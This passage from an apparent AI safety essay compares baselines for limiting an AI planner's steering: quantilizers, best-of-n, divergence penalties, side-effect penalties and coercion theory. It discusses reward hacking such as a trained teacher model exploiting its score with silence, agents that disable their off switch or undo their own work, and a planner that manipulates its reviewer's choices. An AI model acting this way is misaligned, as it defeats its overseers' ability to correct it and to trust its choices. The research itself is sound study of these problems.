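The argument continued in 2025 and 2026. A later comment under Belrose and Pope's essay said that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing, since a simpler specification leaves more bits free. Another commenter doubted that counting then adds anything, and gave the example of a coin that comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but one can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The same commenter described a game-playing system that had learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Moving the coin in a couple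 of percent of training games fixed the problem, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted the new games.

In a May 2026 exchange, one participant used Bertrand's paradox to argue against confident predictions about an AI's goals. The other replied that friendly goals are a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any way of dividing them up, so nobody needs to pick the right division. The first answered that evolution repeatedly produces legs, even though hardly any of the DNA sequences that could build a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs.

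The appeal to "almost any way of dividing them up" is the right kind of defense, because a conclusion that holds under every reasonable weighting doesn't depend on a neutral one. But the defense still requires a list of reasonable weightings, and the DNA example shows that the list may omit a real process. For the ferry, the five weightings already range from 0.1% to 99.9%.

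## Taking the plans people would write as the reference

Bensinger allowed that we trust many plans because people wrote them. That suggests using the probability that a person given the task would write each plan as the baseline, which doesn't require counting plans or measuring their length. The engineers' record in the grid example was a baseline of this kind. Padding the list of plans doesn't distort this baseline either. If someone splits the ferry plan into 98 timetables, people are no more likely to choose a ferry than before, so the timetables share the ferry's original probability.

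A planner that only imitated people would plan no better than they do. To be useful, it has to favor some of the plans people might write over others, and most work on this baseline is about limiting how much it does so.

### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such limit. Taylor was worried about AI systems that maximize a utility function which leaves out something their operators care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which introduced Taylor's work, gives the example of a system that trades stocks to make money, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

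Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, such as the probability that a person would take each action, and an estimate of each action's utility. It ranks the actions by estimated utility and keeps the top ones that together make up a fraction q of the base probability. It then picks one of these at random, weighted by base probability.

Suppose the plans that engineers write for a grid fall into five kinds. Ranked from best to worst by estimated utility, these kinds make up 2%, 8%, 30%, 40% and 20% of the plans. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps the top two kinds, which together make up 10% of the base distribution. It proposes the best kind 20% of the time and the second best 80%. With q = 0.2, it adds ten percentage points from the third kind, so it proposes the top three kinds 10%, 40% and 50% of the time. If q is one, the quantilizer imitates the engineers.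 As q approaches zero, it always picks the best plan that any engineer might write.

### Where the guarantee comes from

A quantilizer's amplification ratio is at most 1/q, meaning it never chooses a plan more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. It divides the base probability of each plan it keeps by q, except that the plan at the cutoff may get less, and it gives the rest zero probability.

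Now give each plan a cost of zero or more, standing for any harm that the utility estimate misses. Nobody has to know what the costs are. Write D(a) for the base probability of plan a, Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability and c(a) for the cost. Then

expected cost = sum of Q(a) × c(a) ≤ sum of (D(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under D

If q is 10% and plans drawn from the base distribution cost 5 on average, the quantilizer's plans cost at most 50 on average. Their average cost reaches 50 only if all the cost falls on plans the quantilizer keeps, as it would in the example if the top two kinds of plan cost 50 each and the others cost nothing. If every plan costs 5, the quantilizer's average is also 5, and if only the lowest-ranked kinds are costly, it is zero.

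The derivation uses only the cap on the amplification ratio, so it isn't limited to quantilizers. Any planner whose ratio is at most r has an expected cost at most r times that of the reference distribution, whatever the reference is. If we set the cost to one for plans that lead to some outcome and zero for all others, the same bound applies to the outcome's probability. Engineers make a region dependent on one supplier once in 1,000 cases, so a planner with a ratio of at most ten relative to their record does so at most once in 100.

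The utility estimate doesn't appear in the derivation either, so the bound holds even if the planner ranks plans to suit its own goals. This makes the bound useful against steering, but it holds only if the plan is actually drawn at random. A planner that submits its favorite plan has an amplification ratio of one divided by that plan's base probability, which may be enormous. One way to enforce the cap is to have another system generate the plans and make the random draw, so that the planner only ranks them.

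### The sense in which quantilizing is optimal

No other way of choosing gets more estimated utility than a quantilizer while keeping the same guarantee for every possible cost function. If a planner chose plan 417 more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, and only that plan had a cost, the planner's expected cost would be more than 1/q times the base cost, which breaks the guarantee. So any planner that keeps the guarantee must choose each plan at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. A quantilizer gets the most estimated utility under that cap by giving the best plan as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to one.

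The argument assumes that hidden effects are always harmful. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when they can also be beneficial. If a plan can be much better than its estimate but only slightly worse, either maximizing the estimate or imitating people gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If it can be much better or much worse, only imitation has any guarantee. Imitation keeps the hidden benefits of human plans along with the hidden harms, while a quantilizer may discard the plans that had the benefits.

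This could matter for large projects. Suppose that ordinary grid plans have distant effects that nobody has estimated, with harms averaging 1,000 and benefits averaging 1,005. Copying the engineers is then slightly beneficial, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could multiply the harms by ten and lose all the benefits. MIRI lists poor performance when ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad among the known weaknesses of quantilizers.

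Carey also tested quantilizers on three tasks whose stated reward differed from what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for example, a player could run up the score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Systems trained to maximize the stated reward scored highly on it but did poorly by the designer's standard in all three tasks. The quantilizers did better than these systems every time, even though only the pinball game met the conditions for the guarantee. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better at making a simulated one-legged robot hop, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including pinball. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on the best human demonstrations, so they only approximated the ideal version in the theorem.

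### Human practice isn't neutral

A guarantee of at most ten times the expected harm from the plans people would write gives little protection if that harm is already high. It gives none against outcomes that people already bring about more than 10% of the time, because ten times that probability is more than one. Suppose that 12% of engineers' plans give the main contract to a firm where many of the engineers used to work. A planner with the goal of enriching the firm could rank those plans highest, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then choose the firm every time without breaking its guarantee.

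The engineers in this case were also steering contracts to the firm. A planner that copied them exactly would send the firm contracts at the engineers' usual rate, yet it would have an amplification ratio of one and score zero bits of selection. A planner that ignored the old ties and chose contractors on merit would register as a departure. The human baseline measures how far a planner departs from human practice, not whether that practice was fair.

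Using familiar plans as the reference still gives some protection against harmful ones. MIRI's example is a system that could reduce cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. People rarely propose this, so a quantilizer rarely does either, even if a flaw in its utility function scores the plan highly. Taylor's approach limits dangerous delegation in a similar way. An agent that only has to reach some threshold of success might do so by building a second agent that maximizes without restraint, but a quantilizer will avoid this if it is rare in the base distribution. That protection probably weakens as people get used to handing work to powerful AI systems, since many recent human plans will then involve such delegation.

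### Best-of-n selection and divergence penalties

Two common methods in machine learning also start from a trusted distribution and move toward higher scores. One is best-of-n selection, which makes any plan at most n times as likely as it would be in a single draw, so its amplification ratio is at most n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives its exact distribution when no two outputs have the same score. If a single draw scores no higher than plan a with probability F, and strictly lower with probability G, best-of-n selects a with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ.

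Best of ten therefore has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.1, but the plans it picks rank lower on average. When there are many plans and each is improbable, the quantilizer always picks from the top tenth of the base distribution, and its picks average the 95th percentile. The best of ten draws is in the top tenth only 65% of the time and averages about the 91st percentile.

Errors in the scoring can still cause losses under the cap. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that in the worst case, the loss grows at least in proportion to √n times the scoring model's error, so taking four times as many draws can double the loss. This is consistent with the general bound, under which selection can multiply the average squared error by at most n, and therefore the typical error by at most √n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of candidates that are unlike the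 model's typical output, where the scoring model is least reliable.

The other method trains the model to get high scores while penalizing it for moving away from a base model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the plans the planner chooses, of the logarithm of the planner's probability divided by the base probability. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that, with a penalty of strength β, the ideal result multiplies each base probability by e^(score/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. This is the Boltzmann optimizer again, with 1/β as the optimizing power. If scores lie between zero and one, the amplification ratio is at most e^(1/β), or about 22,000 when β is 0.1, but the ratio has no upper limit if scores have none.

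A limit on KL divergence alone doesn't cap the amplification ratio, because KL is an average. A planner could follow the base distribution 99.9% of the time and, the other 0.1%, pick a plan that people would write once in a trillion cases. The KL divergence would be only about 0.03 bits, but the amplification ratio for that plan would be a billion. If the plan does a trillion units of harm, it adds 1 unit to the expected harm under the base distribution and a billion units to the planner's.

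Rényi divergences lie between these two kinds of limit. They have an adjustable order, and a higher order gives more weight to large ratios. At order one, the Rényi divergence equals KL. As the order goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, so limiting it is the same as capping the amplification ratio. The table shows how far a planner could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome under limits that all correspond to 3.3 bits, or a factor of ten.

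| Limit relative to the base distribution | Highest possible chance of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Amplification ratio of at most 10 | 0.001% |
| Best of ten draws | 0.001% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2, at most 3.3 bits | 0.3% |
| KL divergence, at most 3.3 bits | 20% |

Total variation distance, which Oberman used to measure an adviser's power, is an even weaker limit. A planner allowed a distance of 0.1 could give a 10% chance to a plan that no person would write.

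### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows what this weakness of KL means for training. It treats a model's score as its true value plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that large values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, a model can reach any average score you like, with as little KL divergence as you like, while being no more useful than the base model.

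A policy can raise its average score by about c by producing outputs with an enormous score t only a fraction c/t of the time, however large t is. If scores are heavy-tailed, such outputs are common enough under the reference that the policy's KL divergence from it shrinks toward zero as t grows. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the KL penalty makes true value rise without limit.

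Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are networks trained to predict human ratings. They sampled tens of thousands of texts and also searched for texts that would get abnormally high scores. The scores looked light-tailed. Their proof shows that a KL limit permits the problem, but they point out that a bounded reward prevents it and that training may not find the low-divergence policies they proved exist.

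In a follow-up, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced KL with Rényi divergences of order above one. They proved that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, any fixed limit on the divergence then allows the average score to rise only by a finite amount. Best-of-n selection is also safe in this respect, and its scores grow only as a power of log n. Common reward models tend to look light-tailed, so in their experiments they made the rewards heavy-tailed artificially, and separately attacked a reward model with unusual strings of text. In both settings, a higher-order Rényi penalty kept the proxy score closer to a trusted one than a KL penalty did.

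Their solution also includes the quantilizer as an extreme case. Under a limit of order α, the best policy drops every plan that scores below some threshold and multiplies the base probability of each remaining plan by its margin over the threshold raised to the power 1/(α − 1). At order two, a plan that clears the threshold by twice as much gets twice the boost. As the order grows, the power approaches zero and every plan above the threshold gets the same boost, which is the quantilizer's rule.

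### Tasks that no person has planned

All these limits work by multiplying base probabilities, so they can't help a planner find a plan that people would never write. Engineers have planned many regional grids, but nobody has written a working plan for whole-brain emulation. If the human record contains no plan that both succeeds and wins approval, the baseline has no plans to divide its probability among.

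A model trained on human writing will assign some small probability to such a plan, but amplifying that probability can also make side effects more likely. If a fraction s of the plans drawn from the model would succeed, the planner needs an amplification ratio of at least 1/s to succeed reliably. The same ratio allows a side effect with base probability h to become as likely as h/s. For example, if one plan in a million succeeds and one in 100 million has the side effect, the chance of the side effect can rise to 1%. If the side effect is as common as success, the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is therefore useful for a hard task only if harmful plans are much rarer than successful ones. Bensinger argued that among random plans for the hardest tasks, most of the successful ones are harmful. Reviewers can reject plans with harms they would refuse, but they will miss harms they have no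 criterion for.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful. Its example is asking a language model how a good person would accomplish some task. One sample is very unlikely to describe taking over the world, but also very unlikely to solve a problem in quantum chemistry. Taking the best of many samples helps with the chemistry by selecting for less likely authors, who might include a biologist more capable than any now alive or a deceptive AI pretending to be one. It also takes a lot of computation, since even a million samples add at most 20 bits of selection.

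A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't sample from a trusted distribution, not to make generative models safer, and that this applies when the distribution is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering. This seems right, and it fits the regional grid better than it fits brain emulation. The same commenter thought the trade-off between filtering and safety mattered less than the possibility that the training distribution was already unsafe. Another suggested feeding a model's best outputs back into its training, so that its representation of a good biologist would gradually improve. The post's author wasn't reassured, because there could be a continuous path from an average person to a dangerous AI.

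Divergence penalties involve a similar trade-off. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that a penalized system can perform close to optimally only if the reference policy or the proxy reward is already good enough. Loosening the penalty gives the system more room both to improve and to exploit mistakes in the reward.

### A model of people differs from people

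Even for familiar tasks, we have only a model of the distribution of human plans, and the model's breadth depends on the information it is given. A very good predictor, given details of which engineer is working on which grid, might put nearly all its probability on one plan, leaving a quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. If the input specifies only that some engineer is planning some grid, the predictor will spread its probability over many plans. Deciding what information to give the model is therefore another way of choosing the baseline.

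*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a more serious problem. A planner that stays close to a model of people may not stay close to the people themselves. A careful imitator has to give some probability to actions the people it imitates would never take, because it can't rule them out. Suppose people never do X and the imitator gives X a probability of 1%. A planner that matches the imitator exactly, and so does X 1% of the time, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

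Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Any hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event E occurs and then predicts ruthless maximization of a reward. Until E happens, the data fit both equally well. The variant's program is longer only by the bits needed to describe E, the reward and a search for good actions. If that comes to 50 bits, the variant gets at least 2^(−50) times the original's weight. So once E happens, a planner can maximize the reward while diverging from the imitator by about 50 bits over its whole lifetime, however decent the people were.

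More training data barely helps. It makes simple unprecedented events harder to find, but the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Capping the amplification ratio solves the heavy-tail problem but not this one. The imitator gives the ruthless behavior at least 2^(−50) of the probability that the planner does, so the ratio is at most 2^50. A cap low enough to exclude this behavior would also exclude any other behavior with as large a ratio, which may include the plans people wanted for a hard task.

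Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral. They trained it to play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Over a whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), it could diverge from the base model by at most 10 or 20 nats. A nat is about 1.4 bits. The model learned to say nothing, and the student then tended to say nothing back, which the scoring system rated as neutral. Once the silence had begun, continuing it added very little to the divergence.

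Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly responds with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they were right, the trained model differed more from real people than from the base model imitating them. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat version 89% of the time. The experiment shows a trained system exploiting a simple behavior that the imitator hadn't ruled out. It doesn't confirm the theorem, because Mixtral isn't an ideal imitator and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

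They propose an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the person and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks for human help with the remaining probability. If the true model is in the set, no action gets more probability than the person would give it, so a limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person. The same reasoning applies to a quantilizer's cap. When the paper appeared, nobody knew how to compute such an imitator efficiently. It would also presumably ask for help most often on tasks that no person has planned, where the plausible models' probabilities differ most.

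### Plans that are harmless one at a time

MIRI also reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose engineers choose supplier A for 10% of regional grids. As with the engineers' former employer, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can choose A every time. This may be harmless in one region, but if ten regions each run their own quantilizer, all ten may depend on A, which could then shut down the whole country. Ten independent engineers would all choose A only once in ten billion cases.

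Each quantilizer here stayed within its cap of ten, but caps multiply when choices are combined, so ten quantilizers together allow a ratio of ten billion. This matters when the harm comes from the combination, but not when the harms in different regions simply add up, because then the total is still at most ten times the engineers' total. Treating all ten grids as one plan and quantilizing once would limit the chance of universal dependence to one in a billion, but would leave much less room for improving each grid.

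The same thing can happen inside a single plan. A planner that is at most twice as likely as a person to choose each of 30 steps can still be about a billion times as likely to produce the whole sequence, without any step looking unusual.

### Planners trained by reinforcement learning

The planners of 2026 have gone through heavy reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself instead of selecting among its outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* explains that best-of-n can return only what the base model happened to produce, while training can make extremely rare behavior common. It also warns against judging the danger only by how far the model has moved from its starting point, since the scores may be accurate in the direction of a large move, and a small move may be enough to reach an error in them.

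None of the papers discussed here measures how far a 2026 planner has moved from human text. A developer with access to both models could measure a planner's distance from its base model by comparing the probabilities that the two assign to the same plans. The distance should be totalled over each whole plan, as Cohen and colleagues recommend for conversations, because averages per token can be misleading. A difference of 0.01 bits per token adds up to 20 bits over a plan of 2,000 tokens. The planner's plans would then typically be about a million times likelier than they were under the base model, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 allows at most a factor of ten. This comparison would still measure only the distance from a model of human text, which in the teaching experiment was probably smaller than the distance from people.

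## Taking inaction or the reviewer's own choice as the reference

Human plans are of little use as a baseline for a task that nobody has planned before, but doing nothing is always available as a comparison. Researchers studying AI side effects were testing this baseline by 2018. A side effect is a change that an AI agent makes to its surroundings and that its task doesn't need. For example, a robot carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way because its reward depends only on the box. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so researchers tried a general penalty for changing things, which required them to choose a baseline for measuring change.

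### Three baselines for side effects

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into a baseline state and a measure of deviation from it. At each step the agent receives

reward = task reward − β × deviation of the current state from the baseline state

where β sets how much changes matter relative to the task. Walking around a vase costs only a little time, so a moderate penalty is enough to save the vase. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and there the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty.

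They compared three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since then. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had taken its earlier actions but done nothing instead of its latest one.

The starting state has some appeal because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, as *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) points out. But people also keep improving it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) therefore draws the line between benefit and harm at the value the world would have with no agent deployed. In its toy example, the starting state would be worth about 4.1 if it never changed, and continued human activity adds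 3.7. An agent that brought the total to 6 would look helpful compared with the starting state, although people would have reached 7.8 without it.

The choice of deviation measure is separate from the choice of baseline. Unreachability measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Relative reachability measures how many states have become harder to reach than they would be from the baseline. In a world with ten possible states, if the agent could have reached eight from the baseline but can now reach only six of those eight, the penalty is 2/10, or 0.2. Attainable utility applies the same idea to a set of goals, measuring how much the agent's ability to achieve each one has changed.

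### What the simulated agents did

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in small simulated grid worlds. In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal, and the agent should leave the dish alone. In the Vase world, the agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks, and should then leave it safe. In the Box world, the agent should push a box that blocks its way to the side instead of into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently. A fourth world has an off switch that the agent can disable. The table shows the results for relative reachability.

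| World | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish off the belt | Leaves the dish | Leaves the dish |
| Vase | Keeps the vase safe | Usually puts it back on the belt | Keeps the vase safe |
| Box | Pushes it to the side | Pushes it to the side | Pushes it to the side |
| Off switch | Leaves it working | Disables it if only losses count | Not run in this study |

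The agent with the starting-state baseline interfered with the diner because eating the dish is irreversible. Once the food is gone, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, and the penalty is the same whether the agent caused that change or only allowed it.

With the inaction baseline, the agent had no reason to stop the diner, since the diner would have eaten anyway. But the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an unbroken vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. The agent collected its reward for rescuing the vase and then put it back on the belt to break, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

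The deviation measure could hide a bad baseline's flaws or make a good baseline fail. Unreachability failed in the Box world with every baseline. Moving the box in any direction made the baseline state unreachable and brought the maximum penalty, so the agent took the shortest route and ruined the box. The same insensitivity helped in the Sushi world when the starting state was the baseline. That state was unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty had no influence and the agent behaved well.

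With the inaction baseline, none of the four versions of relative reachability passed both the vase test and the off-switch test. The versions differed in whether they counted gains in what the agent could reach as well as losses, and in whether they counted delays or only permanent changes. The version that counted only permanent losses kept the vase safe, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible. But both versions that counted only losses let the agent disable its off switch, because staying on is a gain in what it can reach. With the versions that also counted gains, the agent left the switch alone but put the vase back on the belt.

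These agents were very simple, and the results are now mostly of historical interest as evidence about what AI systems do. But the incentives come from how the penalty is calculated, so a more capable agent with the same penalty would have them too.

### Delayed effects and offsetting

Stepwise inaction did best in these tests, but it can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break even if the agent then does nothing, so a comparison with inaction when the vase lands won't count the break as the agent's effect. The usual remedy is to predict, at each step, what would follow if the agent stopped acting now, and compare that with what would have followed if it had stopped one step earlier. The break then counts as an effect of dropping the vase.

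Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step doesn't catch everything. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an agent that has to leave the house to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent gets the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. After that, a broken vase is the default, so closing the door earns nothing. The same problem arises when a car has accelerated toward a pedestrian crossing. At the next step, the car will hit the pedestrian if the driver does nothing, so braking counts as a deviation.

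Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both offsetting, because each undoes something the agent did earlier. The inaction baseline encourages both, while the stepwise baseline encourages neither. So protection against delayed harm comes with an incentive to undo good work, unless the agent has some other way to know which of its effects were the point of the task.

The task reward might prevent offsetting. If the agent keeps earning reward while the vase is safe, it won't put the vase back, and the inaction baseline can then handle the door. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, considered this solution unsatisfactory. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other harm in the finished state. Many tasks also have no clear end, and an agent that keeps earning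 reward after the job is done has a reason to resist being switched off. They concluded that the field needed a new baseline.

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method used inaction as a filter. It rewarded the agent for preserving its ability to do other tasks later, but counted only tasks that would still have been possible had it done nothing. The filter stopped the agent from ever taking the sushi, which it had otherwise done in every episode to keep future tasks involving the dish possible. In a neural network version meant for larger worlds, the filter reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. The paper took the default policy as given and left how to choose one to future work.

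### Newer reference actions

Later researchers have mostly picked a reference action to suit their application. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps stepwise inaction, because an agent that does nothing then gets no penalty, and penalizes only changes for the worse. For language model agents, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) allows any designated cautious action, such as deferring or doing nothing. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures harm against an action that the designer specifies or that a baseline policy supplies. One of its examples is surgery on early-stage patients, who may end up worse off than with a less invasive treatment. The natural reference there is another treatment, so the comparison is closer to one between two plans.

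*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) judges side effects by whether the user authorized them. It tested 11 leading language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks and found violations in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 38.8% when the instructions were ambiguous, compared with an average of 8.4% for other kinds of task. Authorization is a sensible standard for an executor, which might act outside the approved plan, but it can't distinguish between a planner's options, because the reviewer would authorize any of them.

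### Why inaction suits a choice among plans badly

Under the inaction baseline, every approved plan has probability zero, because without action nobody builds the grid. Whichever plan the planner picks therefore has an infinite amplification ratio and an infinite score in bits. We can still measure a plan's distance from inaction, but that distance measures the size of the plan's effects.

Suppose one plan for the regional grid needs 400 kilometers of new lines and leaves the region dependent on one supplier, while another needs 600 kilometers and uses five suppliers. If we measure deviation from inaction by the amount of construction, the single-supplier plan looks more modest. A measure like relative reachability would do better, since dependence closes off things the region could otherwise have done. But if two plans differ only in which of two equally good firms gets the contract, they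 are equally far from inaction on either measure. If a planner chose the first firm for ten regions in a row, which would happen about once in 1,000 tries with a fair coin, its distance from inaction would be the same as if it had alternated between the firms.

The baseline can also distort a plan if someone builds the penalty into the planner's objective. Suppose a new grid would end the blackouts that were about to close a factory. With inaction as the baseline, the factory's survival is a deviation, so the planner has a small incentive to choose a plan under which the factory closes anyway. If the baseline were the starting state, the planner would have an incentive to keep open an old power station that its owners had already decided to shut.

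Lindner and colleagues also point out that small actions in chaotic environments lead to large differences in detail, so almost anything the agent does takes the world far from the inaction baseline. A strong penalty for this distance stops the agent from acting, while a weak one allows real harm along with the irrelevant changes. A regional grid will alter where people live and work for decades under any plan, and most of those changes have nothing to do with the planner's goals.

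The side-effects literature contains an idea close to steering. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper defines interference as departing from the default for some purpose other than the task. The test for it is to set the task reward to zero and check whether the agent could still gain by departing from the default. This works in the sushi example because the agent can take the dish whether or not it has a destination. The test is hard to apply to a planner because removing the task also removes the approved plans to choose among. If the task stays, every approved plan departs from inaction for the task's sake.

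### The idle driver and the expected driver

Doing nothing isn't always neutral or safe. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, which will probably crash if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues had noted in 2018 that a car on a winding road would crash whenever the agent driving it stopped acting, so the agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

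The example is even stranger from another driver's point of view. If we measure people's effect on us against what would happen if they stopped steering, everyone else on the road affects us enormously at every moment by continuing to steer. If we instead compare with a world where they never left home, the roads would be empty, and their main effect on us would be to stop us from driving much faster. Neither comparison seems to capture what we mean when we say that a driver did something to us.

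One suggested alternative is to compare what an agent did with what the person affected expected it to do. We expect other drivers to drive normally, so by this standard normal driving has almost no effect, while a driver who passes out and causes a pile-up has a large one. The proposal was meant to describe what people experience as an impact, not how to build a penalty. It needs a lot of information from people, and their expectations may not be well defined. Someone surprised by a friend's behavior may also feel they should have seen it coming.

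For a planner, the expected baseline has the advantage of comparing one plan with another instead of with no plan. Its weakness is that expectations adapt. Suppose the reviewer at first sees a 2% chance that the planner will propose a single-supplier grid. The first such proposal scores 5.6 bits. After nine of them, the reviewer might put the chance of another at 90%, and the tenth would score only 0.15 bits. A planner could therefore bring its score close to zero by steering regularly.

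Fixing the baseline in advance prevents this. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way to price the risk of an agent's actions, with the reference action written into the contract so that the operator can't later choose whichever default makes the agent's effect look smallest. A reviewer could similarly record their expectations before the first plan arrives and keep using them. That would stop the baseline from drifting, though the original expectations might still be unfair.

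### Expected and required conduct

Philosophers met this difficulty when they tried to define a threat. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off unless they comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do, so telling the two apart requires a baseline. The standard starting point is Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry describes as by far the most influential of the early articles on the subject.

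Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning for no reason. One day the owner promises to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer when compared with what normally happens, because it makes the slave better off, but a threat when compared with what morality requires, which is no beating and no slavery. Kiener calls these the statistical and the moral baseline in *Coercion*, an article for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Nozick's rule was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat. Critics have objected to how Nozick understood the two baselines and to using the recipient's preference to choose between them.

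The planner's case has the same structure. The planner that copied the engineers' habit of giving 12% of main contracts to their old firm scored zero because it matched the expected baseline. But if the firm should win only 2% of the time on merit, the planner has made it six times as likely to win as under the required baseline, which is 2.6 bits in the firm's favor.

Expected conduct is also a poor guide when a departure from it is innocent. A course handout, *Coercion* (2026), gives Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises prices. The customers are worse off than usual, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer. Similarly, a planner that switches to a new supplier after a price rise departs from its habit without steering.

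So the required baseline seems better suited to the complaint about steering, but someone has to specify what it requires. The reviewer's approval can't do this, because it shows only that each plan is acceptable. The requirement has to concern how the planner chooses, such as a duty to treat bidders impartially. Where no such duty applies, the baseline doesn't determine which plan to expect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer held that several baselines are useful for judging coercion and that the right one depends on what is at issue. The same seems true here, since an auditor looking for sudden changes in a planner's behavior needs the expected baseline, while a losing bidder with a complaint needs the required one.

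### What the reviewer would have chosen

The planner works for the reviewer, so perhaps it should choose as the reviewer would. Oberman used a similar baseline for an adviser, which was what the person would have done alone. But the reviewer can't write the plans alone, so the baseline here has to be what they would pick if shown the whole approved set.

With only the information they have now, the reviewer will often have no favorite. Suppose they rank the 1,000 grid plans by cost and reliability, 60 tie for first place, and 12 of those 60 depend on a single supplier. The reviewer can object if the planner picks one of the other 940, because they rank those plans lower. But a planner with goals of its own can usually pursue them almost as well within the 60. If it picks one of the 12, its score depends on how we weight the tied plans. Equal weights give a 20% chance of dependence and a score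 of 2.3 bits, but to use them we again have to decide what counts as one plan.

The reviewer would pick a plan if they had to, so we could shuffle the 60 plans, ask them to choose one, and repeat this until we had a distribution. That would be a baseline for one person, including habits such as picking whatever is near the top of the list. If the planner writes the list and the summaries, it can influence the reviewer's choice and therefore the baseline. Suppose it puts a single-supplier plan first and the reviewer always takes the first of several equal plans. The planner's choice then matches the reviewer's exactly and scores zero.

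More information would break many of the ties. The informed version of the baseline is what the reviewer would choose if they understood all the consequences of every plan. This much better describes what the reviewer wants from a planner. It can also settle whether a run of single-supplier grids has an innocent cause, such as cheaper maintenance.

However, someone has to know the plans' consequences. If the reviewer knew them, they could rank the plans themselves, and the planner would have little freedom left to misuse. The reviewer needs a capable planner, and worries about how it will choose, because they lack this knowledge. Asking the planner to describe the consequences gives it control over the baseline. Independent AI advisers could help, to the extent that they understand the plans and don't share the planner's goals.

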